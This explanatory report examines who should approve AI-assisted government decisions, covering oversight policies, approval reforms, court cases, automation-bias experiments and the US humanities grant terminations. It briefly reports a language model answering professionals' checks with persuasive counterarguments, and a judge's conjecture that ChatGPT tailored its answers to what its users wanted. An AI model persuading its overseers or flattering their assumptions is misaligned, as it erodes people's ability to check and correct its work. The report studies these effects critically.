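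Capture can also happen without a biased appointment. A construction company can pay someone to attend every meeting, but few ordinary taxpayers will attend. The supplier of the AI tool has an even stronger interest in the committee that reviews it. Fixed terms, published declarations of interests and an appointing body outside the programme help, but they don't give volunteers more time to read 14-page drafts.

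Some committees approve decisions without hiding who was responsible. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee has nine members, four of them outsiders whom the chancellor appoints. The Bank publishes each member's vote by name, and MPs question members individually. This largely answers the complaint that committees spread blame. But these members are paid specialists who repeatedly make the same kind of decision, so this arrangement suits a forecast or an interest rate better than a dispute about a road.

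The other common objection is delay. *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter from the British Treasury to all ministers, calls consultation "an industry of dither and delay" that often misses the people who know most about the issue. It says ministers should normally decide and act, and consult formally only where the law or fairness requires it or they see a good case for it. However, the letter also favours involving more people "earlier and more directly", which suits AI work well. If outsiders see the prompt before the economist runs it, somebody can add buses to the list of options in a minute, whereas adding them after the appraisal is finished means starting again.

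### Approval before anyone uses the tool

The officials and committees above are mostly asked to approve individual decisions. Some argue that this is often too late, and that the important choice is whether to adopt the AI system at all.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

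Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm when it is wrong, and most of the research Green reviews suggests they don't. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and the usual suggestions for achieving it, such as explaining the algorithm to the official, often make people trust wrong answers more.

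If Green is right, requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. It makes a faulty tool look safe, so an agency adopts something it would otherwise have had to repair or reject. It also shifts blame onto the people overseeing the tool. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology hadn't failed. In the transport ministry, senior officials could buy a drafting tool that regularly double-counts benefits, promise parliament that economists check every page, and discipline the economist when an error gets through.

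Green therefore wants to put the burden on the agency's leaders, in two stages. The agency first justifies in writing why the tool is appropriate for this kind of decision. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, Green asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
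|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

The agency must also show that the planned oversight works. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring it after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's case and must give approval before the agency can use the tool. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's consent before using surveillance technology.

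The grid gives plausible answers for economic work. Predicting this quarter's growth needs little discretion, so a well-tested model could do most of it. Green warns that too much human involvement might make the results worse. Choosing between a bypass and a bus lane means weighing speed, cost, noise and fairness. Green would leave that decision to people alone if nobody had tested the drafting tool on such choices.

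Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare agencies, where an algorithm scores one person at a time, so it doesn't automatically apply to a ministry that drafts appraisals. A language model is also harder to approve in advance than a risk score. The ministry might get approval to use it for summaries, then find that economists use it to choose options and that the vendor has supplied a new version. The approving body would have to specify which uses it allows and which changes require a new application.

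For the second stage, Green suggests that national agencies use something like the public comment procedure for American regulations. Under that procedure the agency still makes the decision, so the public can comment but has no power to approve anything. A city council does have that power, but a busy council can approve a tool without understanding it, just as an official can sign an appraisal without reading it.

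Green's best reply is that approval in advance would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show beforehand that human oversight of a tool works. At present, critics must show that oversight fails, usually after the tool has harmed somebody. Green's proposal seems right for a tool that will draft 100 appraisals, since testing it once on 30 old projects with known flaws would take far less work than discovering the same weakness 20 times. The ministry would still need decision approval for each project.

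### Fewer approvals, faster decisions

Every approver described so far takes time, and advocates of speed argue that governments underestimate the harm delay does. If a safer road or a simpler rule arrives a year late, people go without its benefits for that year, but nobody will hold an inquiry into why the signatures took so long. In America, advocates apply this argument directly to AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's 2025 strategy, describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and calls for federal agencies to adopt it faster. The Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini reflects the same outlook.

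The best detailed evidence for this view comes from Britain and has little to do with AI. HM Treasury's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025) describes eight linked programmes at the tax authority that together went through up to 40 approval and assurance points with the centre of government. Decisions on the High Speed 2 railway could go through up to nine months of successive reviews "with few material changes". In 2023–24, 94% of the housing ministry's activity needed Treasury approval, which often added six weeks or more. The Treasury also found that overlapping controls made it hard for Parliament to tell who had really taken a decision.

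The government plans to approve things "once and done well". Departments can spend more without asking for approval, and the tax authority's 40 approval points should fall to two. Accounting officers take on more of the responsibility under the April 2026 letter that put the reforms into effect. In exchange, Treasury officials will look more closely at departments' internal committees and data.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on what it finds, and even a short one isn't worthwhile if it changes almost nothing. Suppose the ministry's 80 sound projects each have a net benefit of £20 million, and each of the 20 flawed ones would lose £10 million. If benefits are worth 3.5% less for each year of delay, a nine-month review costs about £0.5 million per sound project, or £41 million in total. The review pays for itself if it stops five flawed projects. Rising construction prices and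 the reviewers' salaries would raise that number, but a nine-month review can easily be worthwhile if it regularly finds serious flaws.

The Treasury's cases show that many reviews changed little, but they don't show how many bad proposals departments withheld because they expected a review. In 2024 the Cabinet Office approved all 246 requests to hire contractors at more than £1,000 a day. The Treasury takes this as a sign that departments now manage well by themselves. It could also mean that managers didn't send requests they expected to fail.

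The reforms may also reduce some useful scrutiny. *Managing Public Money* requires a written accounting officer assessment, with a published summary, for projects in the government's major projects portfolio. The Treasury is cutting that portfolio from more than 200 projects to between 80 and 100. Unless departments volunteer assessments for the rest, MPs will see fewer than half as many.

AI strengthens one argument for central control. If five departments use the same drafting tool, each may see a few odd appraisals and treat them as isolated mistakes, whereas a central team could spot the pattern. The team could test the tool and collect reports of errors while departments still approve individual projects. That is close to what the Treasury wants its specialists to do in other fields.

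The British Treasury wants to remove duplicate signatures and leave one accountable person with time to read. The American reformers at DOGE were in more of a hurry, and their 12-minute reviews would have kept the signature but cut most of the reading.

### Who counts as having decided

Courts faced a version of this problem long before AI, because senior officials have long signed what their staff wrote. In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that the Secretary had neither heard nor read their evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled that where a statute requires a full hearing, "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could still take, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the person who decided then considered it.

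By the time the case returned to the Court in 1938, it had emerged that the Secretary had read parts of the bulky record and the agents' brief, and had largely adopted findings prepared by the department's staff. The Court declined to examine the Secretary's thinking, but it overturned the order because the agents had never had a chance to answer the staff's claims. In 1941, the justices said a lower court should never have let lawyers question the Secretary about how the decision was made.

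Together, the Morgan cases require an official to consider the evidence and make it very hard to prove that the official didn't. But in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a highway through a park in Memphis, the Court said that judges may question officials if there is a strong showing of bad faith or the record contains no proper explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected as contrived the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, partly because of internal papers disclosed in the lawsuit. An outsider who suspects that an official merely signed an AI draft will usually need documents, because the official probably won't have to testify.

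The Morgan rule is also narrow. It protected people whose fees the government was setting after a formal hearing. It doesn't give taxpayers a right to have a minister read the Eastmere appraisal. The acting chair's signature on the terminated humanities grants raises a related question about how much of a decision the signer has to make.

An Australian court had to decide whether a letter counted as a decision when the officer who issued it had not read it. In 2014 a tax officer entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter said that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle the debt, including interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake and demanded more interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three federal judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision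 requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never considered waiving the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automation. He had a strong point, because the majority's reasoning lets an agency escape the consequences of a letter by proving that nobody thought about it, which rewards the least careful offices. But under the opposite rule, a software error could bind the government to thousands of promises that no official intended to make.

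Under *Pintarich*, an unread sign-off may still be valid. An official who approves an AI-drafted grant letter without reading it may have intended to award the grant, whereas the tax officer in *Pintarich* never intended to waive the interest. But a ministry that wants its decisions to withstand challenge should record what the approver considered and concluded, as well as the click that sent the letter.

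### Matching the approver to the decision

For a single project, a named official is the best default signatory, provided an assurer from outside the programme has published an opinion. An investment programme also needs somebody to check all 100 appraisals for repeated errors. Independence matters most for forecasts, because governments prefer favourable forecasts and can set policy without controlling the numbers. The decision to adopt an AI system should get the widest review, because the system's faults will affect every later decision. The table shows who would hold authority under each argument.

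| Argument | One project | Investment programme | Forecast | Adoption of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear responsibility | Accounting officer, or the minister by published direction | Accounting officer | Named chief forecaster | Accounting officer |
| Independent judgement | Outside assurer, with a veto over plain errors | Assurer who compares all the appraisals | Independent forecasting body | Testers with no stake in the tool |
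| Knowledge and legitimacy | Official, after advice from local people | Official, after advice from a balanced committee | Expert committee with published votes | Committee that includes users and affected groups |
| Approval before adoption | Official, using only approved tools | Official, with continued monitoring of the tools | Forecasters, using a tested model | Elected body, on the agency's written case |
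| Speed | Programme director, within a spending limit | Department, with one central approval above the limit | Forecasting team | Department that will use it |

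## What experiments show about people and groups reviewing AI advice

An approver with full authority to refuse an appraisal can still sign a bad one because they don't notice what is wrong with it. Experiments are the best way to find out how often people notice, because researchers can compare the decisions people make on the same proposals with and without AI advice. The results give little support to relying on a signature alone. Reviewers followed bad advice in some experiments and ignored good advice in others. Written reasons mostly made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions, and a second approver didn't reliably help.

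Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. High agreement with an AI doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful reviewer also agrees with correct advice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, recommends comparing three groups: people who work alone, people who see only the AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons tied to evidence.

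### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

The experiment closest to reviewing grants or investment projects is reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). It was run with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a competition on access to health care. They had two and a half minutes to decide whether an entry should go on to the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or that recommendation with written reasons.

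The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation.

| AI's recommendation | Screeners did not see it | Screeners saw it | Screeners also saw reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Seeing the AI's recommendation changed about one decision in five, which is the difference between the columns. The AI's reasons made the most difference on matters of judgement, such as whether an entry was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Screeners working alone usually disagreed with the AI's rejections on these points, but more than half accepted them after reading its reasons. In a road appraisal, a similar reason might be that a bus lane is "unlikely to meet the town's needs".

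MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry independently. When the AI recommends rejecting an entry on a matter of judgement, two screeners who can't see the recommendation would both reject the entry about 6% of the time. If both read the recommendation and its reasons, that rises to about 31%, even assuming that they don't influence each other. A second screener therefore protects much less against a bad rejection when both have read the same AI explanation.

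Following the AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong, and versions of the study differ on how much it helped. In the early version, outside judges' ratings suggested that screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation chose better entries than those who also saw its reasons or those who worked without AI. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than people alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest version, in which the recommendation alone improved decisions but the recommendation with reasons did not. In all three versions, adding reasons did not lead to better choices. Wright also reports that reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, so screeners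 turned down more entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

The researchers made the AI strict by telling it to fail any entry that scored below 75% on any criterion, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. The AI passed 42% of entries. Screeners passed 68% when they worked alone, 62% when they saw the AI's recommendation and 57% when they also saw its reasons. In a ministry, whoever chooses such a threshold could change what a committee approves without attending its meetings or signing its decisions.

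Wright calls the participants experienced evaluators, but 113 of them were undergraduates taking a business course. This probably matters less than it seems, because the 72 experts responded to the AI much as everyone else did. It matters more that every screener, including those without a recommendation, could open an AI-written summary of the entry. The experiment therefore measures the effect of AI recommendations, and can't show what people would have decided without any AI. It also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A better one would give reviewers more reason to follow it and make its remaining errors harder to find.

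### Officials, police officers and bankers

Experiments on public-sector decisions give less cause for alarm about automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, as they should have if people were especially inclined to defer to machines.

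A second experiment repeated this result and also found that participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already believe. In a third experiment, Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They may have been unusually alert, because the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

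*'Just like I thought'* found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers can correct an AI when their intuition is right, but they will also reject good advice that challenges a prejudice. An AI draft that recommends a bypass will probably convince a roads director who has wanted one for years.

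The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

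About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men. The rest got advice from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Still, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent it from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced bias against women but not bias over nationality.

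The Commission's accounts of the experiment differ in emphasis, but both can be true. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally. The professionals chose between two applicants and followed the advice in about 55% of cases, while a coin toss would have matched it half the time. This is weak evidence for automation bias, but also a poor result for human oversight. A good overseer would have followed the two models at different rates, or at least rejected the generic model's advice when it depended on gender.

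Another hiring experiment, with 528 participants, found much stronger imitation. People who screened CVs with a racially biased language model reproduced its bias almost perfectly, according to *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI. The vendor calls the participants recruiters, which may overstate their experience.

### Checking what a language model writes

A language model can generate arguments for its answer, which older prediction tools couldn't do. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether such explanations improve decisions in a large experiment that varied how persuasive the text was. People who got explanations were about as accurate as people who saw only the AI's prediction, however persuasive the explanations were. The more persuasive explanations may have made it harder for people to tell correct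 predictions from incorrect ones, but this comes from an exploratory analysis.

Some reviewers stop reasoning for themselves as soon as an answer is available. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a study in which 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online tried seven logic puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot. The researchers distinguish cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator to support one's own reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the machine's judgement as their own. An economist who has AI add up the costs of a bypass is offloading, but one who also accepts its conclusion that the bypass is worth building, without considering the question, is closer to surrender.

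Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked participants to act as loan officers and use an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), a blog post about the work, reports that people avoided examining the AI's rationale when it caused them moral discomfort. Approvers in a ministry may likewise choose not to read the reasons for a recommendation, even when they are easy to view. Approvers who do question the model may be swayed by its replies. The HBS AI Institute, a research group at Harvard, points to work showing that when professionals try to validate a model's output, the model can respond with counterarguments and attempts to persuade them.

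The most favourable recent evidence for human review comes from AI-assisted economics and social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared ways of organising this research over 280 runs, including one in which a lead researcher had to approve the work. Three experts checked the results for critical defects without knowing how each run was organised. The paper concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. The study is closer to a ministry's work than logic puzzles are, because the reviewers examined whole pieces of analysis.

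The scoring rule, however, favours the approver. If the lead researcher found a design flaw and refused to approve a run, the refusal counted as a success. This makes sense for a journal, where publishing a false result is worse than publishing nothing. Under the same rule, a transport committee that claimed to find flaws in all 100 appraisals would have a perfect record despite rejecting 80 sound projects. A fair test of a committee must also count the sound projects it rejects.

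### When a second person has to agree

The four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a transaction, is commonly recommended against corruption. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with a bribery game and found that adding a second official made successful corrupt deals more common. If officials decided independently and either could refuse, a second official would make such deals less common. For example, if half of officials would take a bribe, only a quarter of pairs would.

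In the game, a participant playing a firm could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the researcher tripled. The official could refuse, keep the bribe and do nothing in return, or spend 4 units on a favour that earned the firm 16 and cost the public 24. The public's losses reduced payments to other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds. In some groups one official decided, and in others two officials decided jointly. If the two disagreed, they learned each other's choices and decided again, then had a minute to chat online. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect.

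The veto protected honest officials who held out, but many gave in. In their messages, arguments about profit dominated and crowded out arguments about the harm to others. A selfish official would keep the bribe and do nothing for it, so the firm has to trust the official to return the favour. Pairs were better than individuals at working out that keeping the firm's trust was profitable over ten rounds. Schikora also tested pairs with the same financial incentives as single officials, so the increase in corruption can't be due only to how pairs divided the bribe.

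Later tests had mixed results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied four-eyes approval to the people offering the bribe. This had no effect when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced corruption.

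A monitor with no share in the deal seems to work better. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when participants knew that a monitor might detect, report and penalise it. The games differ too much to compare effect sizes, but the contrast fits the case for an assurer from outside the programme. If the second signatory on a bypass is another roads manager who benefits from a bigger programme, the two may help each other find reasons to approve it.

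None of these bribery experiments involved AI, and overlooking a double-counted benefit isn't corruption. The only experiment here on groups that decide with AI is about creativity. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), 148 teams developed proposals in two stages of about 15 minutes each, first searching for ideas and then selecting among them. Teams had AI at different stages or not at all. Human judges rated the proposals of teams with AI in the search stage about 0.8 standard deviations more creative than those of the comparison teams. If this carries over to government, a committee may gain more from AI when it lists the options, and might think of adding a bus lane, than when it chooses between a bypass and a wider road. The result doesn't show whether AI helps a team catch errors.

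### Remedies that researchers have tried

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons is the most popular remedy, but it has a poor record. It failed to improve decisions at MIT Solve and in the experiment on persuasive explanations, and it didn't affect the Dutch police officers' trust. It helped in one experiment by Biermann and colleagues, described in Walter (2023), where more people recognised that an algorithm was biased after they got a simple explanation of the algorithm. Recognising a bias doesn't ensure that people act on it, though, and the Italian and German professionals didn't act on the one they could see on their screens.

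Some explanations fail because checking them is as hard as doing the original task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of an AI that summarises a passage and then explains its summary. Checking the explanation took as much effort as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. By that standard, a page reference to the traffic count would be a useful explanation in an appraisal, but three fluent paragraphs on regional connectivity would not.

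Warnings have not worked much better. The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination had no visible effect on how often people followed the generic model. In *Too Late to Prune*, teams that had AI during the search scored about 0.5 standard deviations above the comparison teams if they were warned and 0.8 if they were not, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Another idea is to have reviewers make up their own minds before they see the AI's answer. Several MIT Solve screeners suggested this, and *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a design for a document review tool, requires it. Reviewers complete their own evaluation, and then the tool shows it next to the AI's and highlights the differences. The idea is plausible, but *DOCUEVAL* does not test whether it leads to better decisions. Forming a judgment first takes longer, and people may defend their first answer once they have written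 it down. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which treats this tendency as a problem for people who oversee AI, asked reviewers for a first impression, showed them the AI's answer, and gave some of them guidelines for checking it.

Having committee members record their own judgements before seeing the AI's advice would improve the audit trail, even if it doesn't improve decisions. An ordinary approval record shows only the final decision. A ministry that also saved the first judgements could see how often members changed their minds after seeing the advice, and whether the changes were for the better.

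In a simulated flying task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors if they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Many advocates would prefer to judge reviewers on how they decided, because a good process can have an unlucky result. The experiment with Italian and German professionals shows one danger of rewarding results alone. Participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well, and the discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The researchers didn't judge any group on process, so the experiment can't show that doing so would have worked better.

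Giving reviewers more time is an obvious remedy, but the MIT Solve experiment can't show how much it would help, because all the screeners had the same timer. When screeners had the AI's reasons, those who clicked around an entry more were more likely to override a factual rejection. Closer reading may have led them to disagree, or they may have already disagreed and looked harder for evidence. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reports that the logic-puzzle researchers also studied time pressure and incentives.

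A few remedies deserve further testing. In the CV study, taking a test of their own bias beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes. The HBS AI Institute describes planned research on inserting known errors into AI output to keep reviewers alert. This is a form of seeded error test, which measures how many of the planted errors reviewers catch. The ministry would learn from such a test how careful its reviewers are, even if the test didn't make them more careful.

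### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust algorithms more than human experts, while the MIT Solve experiment tested whether a recommendation changes decisions. An official who signs anything that looks professional, whoever wrote it, would show no automation bias in the first test but a large AI effect in the second. A ministry should care more about the second, since a flawed bridge costs the same whether the official who approved it trusts AI in particular or trusts all advice.

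Researchers also disagree about which decisions count as errors. Green worries about officials who defer too much and those who override badly. Walter cites research by Stevenson and Doleac finding that American judges could have jailed considerably fewer people without harming public safety if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations. Independence from the AI is therefore a poor measure of good oversight.

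More accurate AI advice can make human review worse as well as better. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's description of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* discusses the experiment in relation to AI agents that work in many steps, where a human may look only at the end result.

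How often errors occur can also affect whether reviewers read carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by the researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that human overseers become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI gets more reliable. This could happen with the lone reviewer from the free-riding example, who reads carefully only if that changes at least 5 decisions in 100 compared with skimming. When 20 appraisals are flawed, careful reading changes 7 decisions, so the reviewer reads carefully and passes 8 flawed projects. If a better tool cuts the number of flawed appraisals to 14, careful reading would change only 4.9 decisions. The reviewer then skims, misses three-quarters of the flaws and passes 10 or 11 flawed projects, more than before. The ministry would pass fewer flawed projects than it did at the start only if the tool produced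 10 flawed appraisals or fewer.

Bad advice is far more common in most experiments than it would be in a well-run ministry. Participants in the teacher experiments saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence, and MIT Solve's screeners disagreed with the AI on nearly half of the entries when they worked alone. People who often see advice they think is wrong have much more reason to stay alert than an approver whose last 60 AI drafts were fine.

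The results from the experts at MIT Solve and the professionals in Italy and Germany suggest that expertise protects less than one might hope. But some of these tasks gave experts little chance to use what they knew, since a human resources manager has no special insight into who can add up the most numbers in five minutes. A traffic engineer who knows the junction at Eastmere may have a better chance of spotting a forecast for the wrong road.

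The stakes were also low. The Italian and German professionals earned about €4 to €6 each, while MIT Solve's participants received up to $20 or course credit. An official whose career could end over a bad bridge project might read more carefully, or might follow the AI more closely because they could defend the decision to a parliamentary committee by saying that the approved system recommended it.

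### What a short task cannot show about a standing committee

Participants at MIT Solve screened up to 30 entries in a session of 60 to 90 minutes, but a standing committee may use the same AI tool for years. Its members could grow careless after dozens of good drafts, or stop trusting the tool after one embarrassing error. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments that follow people over repeated use, which would help show which of these happens. The wait for feedback would be hard to reproduce even in a long experiment, since a committee may not learn for five years that its traffic forecast was wrong.

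Members of a standing committee also know each other. The finance member who asks about overlapping benefits at every meeting may earn respect for it, or the chair may stop calling on her. In the bribery games, results changed when people played repeatedly, and Schikora's pairs became better at corruption with only ten rounds and a minute of chat. Colleagues of ten years have had much more time to learn which questions are welcome.

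Most experiments give reviewers only two choices, such as pass or fail. A real committee reviewing a proposed bypass can also postpone the decision, ask for last month's traffic count or have the economist look at buses. This should make real committees better at catching errors than the experiments suggest, provided they have the time and authority to use these options. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* treats human review as weak evidence of control unless the reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. Researchers can guarantee all three during an experiment, but in a ministry they depend on who supports the project and how soon the minister plans to announce it.

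## The court record of the US humanities grant terminations

In April 2025 Michael McDonald, the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), objected to parts of a list of grants to cancel, which two outsiders had drawn up with some help from ChatGPT. The outsiders cancelled the grants anyway, in letters that ended with McDonald's name. Unlike reviewers in an experiment, he could not reject what he thought was wrong.

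The NEH is a US federal agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and research. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Associations of scholars and writers sued, together with several people who had lost grants. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so outsiders can follow the sign-off almost day by day.

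### The approval chain Congress set up

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965. Its chair, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, has the power to award grants. The chair has to work with the National Council on the Humanities, a committee of the chair and 26 private citizens. The president chooses these citizens for their knowledge of or commitment to the humanities, and they are supposed to represent scholarly, professional and public views.

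By law, the chair may not approve or reject an application before receiving the council's recommendation, unless the council takes unreasonably long. The council can let the chair decide alone on grants of up to $30,000, but it reviews those decisions afterwards. In practice, panels of outside experts read the applications first, then NEH staff make recommendations, the council advises, and the chair decides. The council's advice isn't binding, but chairs have nearly always followed it.

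The law contains much less on ending a grant. If a grantee substantially fails to do what the grant was for, the chair may count that against the grantee's future applications, stop the grantee from using the NEH's name or require a disclaimer. A general federal regulation also lets agencies terminate awards that no longer serve their priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the NEH for roughly two decades and has served as acting chair, could recall only a couple of terminations. The examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

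Congress had therefore required several layers of review before a historian could be given $60,000, but hardly any before the money could be taken back. McMahon accepts that the council doesn't have to be consulted on every step after an award. Anyone designing a sign-off process could easily leave the same gap, because people who write approval rules usually worry about money going out.

### Spreadsheets and a one-line prompt

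In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. In February he ordered agency heads to review their grants in consultation with DOGE, the cost-cutting office. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with the subjects in the January order as high, medium, low or not applicable.

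On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders. Neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The two men then added more grants to the staff's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each project's short description, the grant's size and whether any money was left, but they didn't read the applications.

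Fox next submitted to ChatGPT the descriptions of grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable, asking of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to start with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The spreadsheet has 1,162 rows of these queries.

The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection counted. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes on the grounds that the industry had influenced municipal officials, a reason with no obvious connection to diversity, equity or inclusion. The answer was also more than 170 characters long, which exceeded the length limit in the instructions. Fox could have checked this with a spreadsheet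 formula. Another grant was for making interactive digital versions of flap books, in which readers lift paper flaps to see what is underneath. ChatGPT said this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Fox could easily have found such errors. He was rechecking grants that NEH staff had already cleared, so each yes contradicted a staff rating. He could have sent the disagreements back to the staff, who had access to the applications. Even 30 of them would probably have shown him that the prompt didn't work.

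Judge McMahon suspects that ChatGPT tailored its reasons to what it inferred Fox and Cavanaugh wanted. That is plausible, because models readily go along with a prompt's assumptions, but it is the judge's conjecture. Testing it would require running the same descriptions through the same model with a neutral question.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's answers affected which grants ended. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden, so roughly 97% were to be cancelled. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they wanted to end any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. Given that aim, even perfectly accurate answers from ChatGPT could have saved very few grants.

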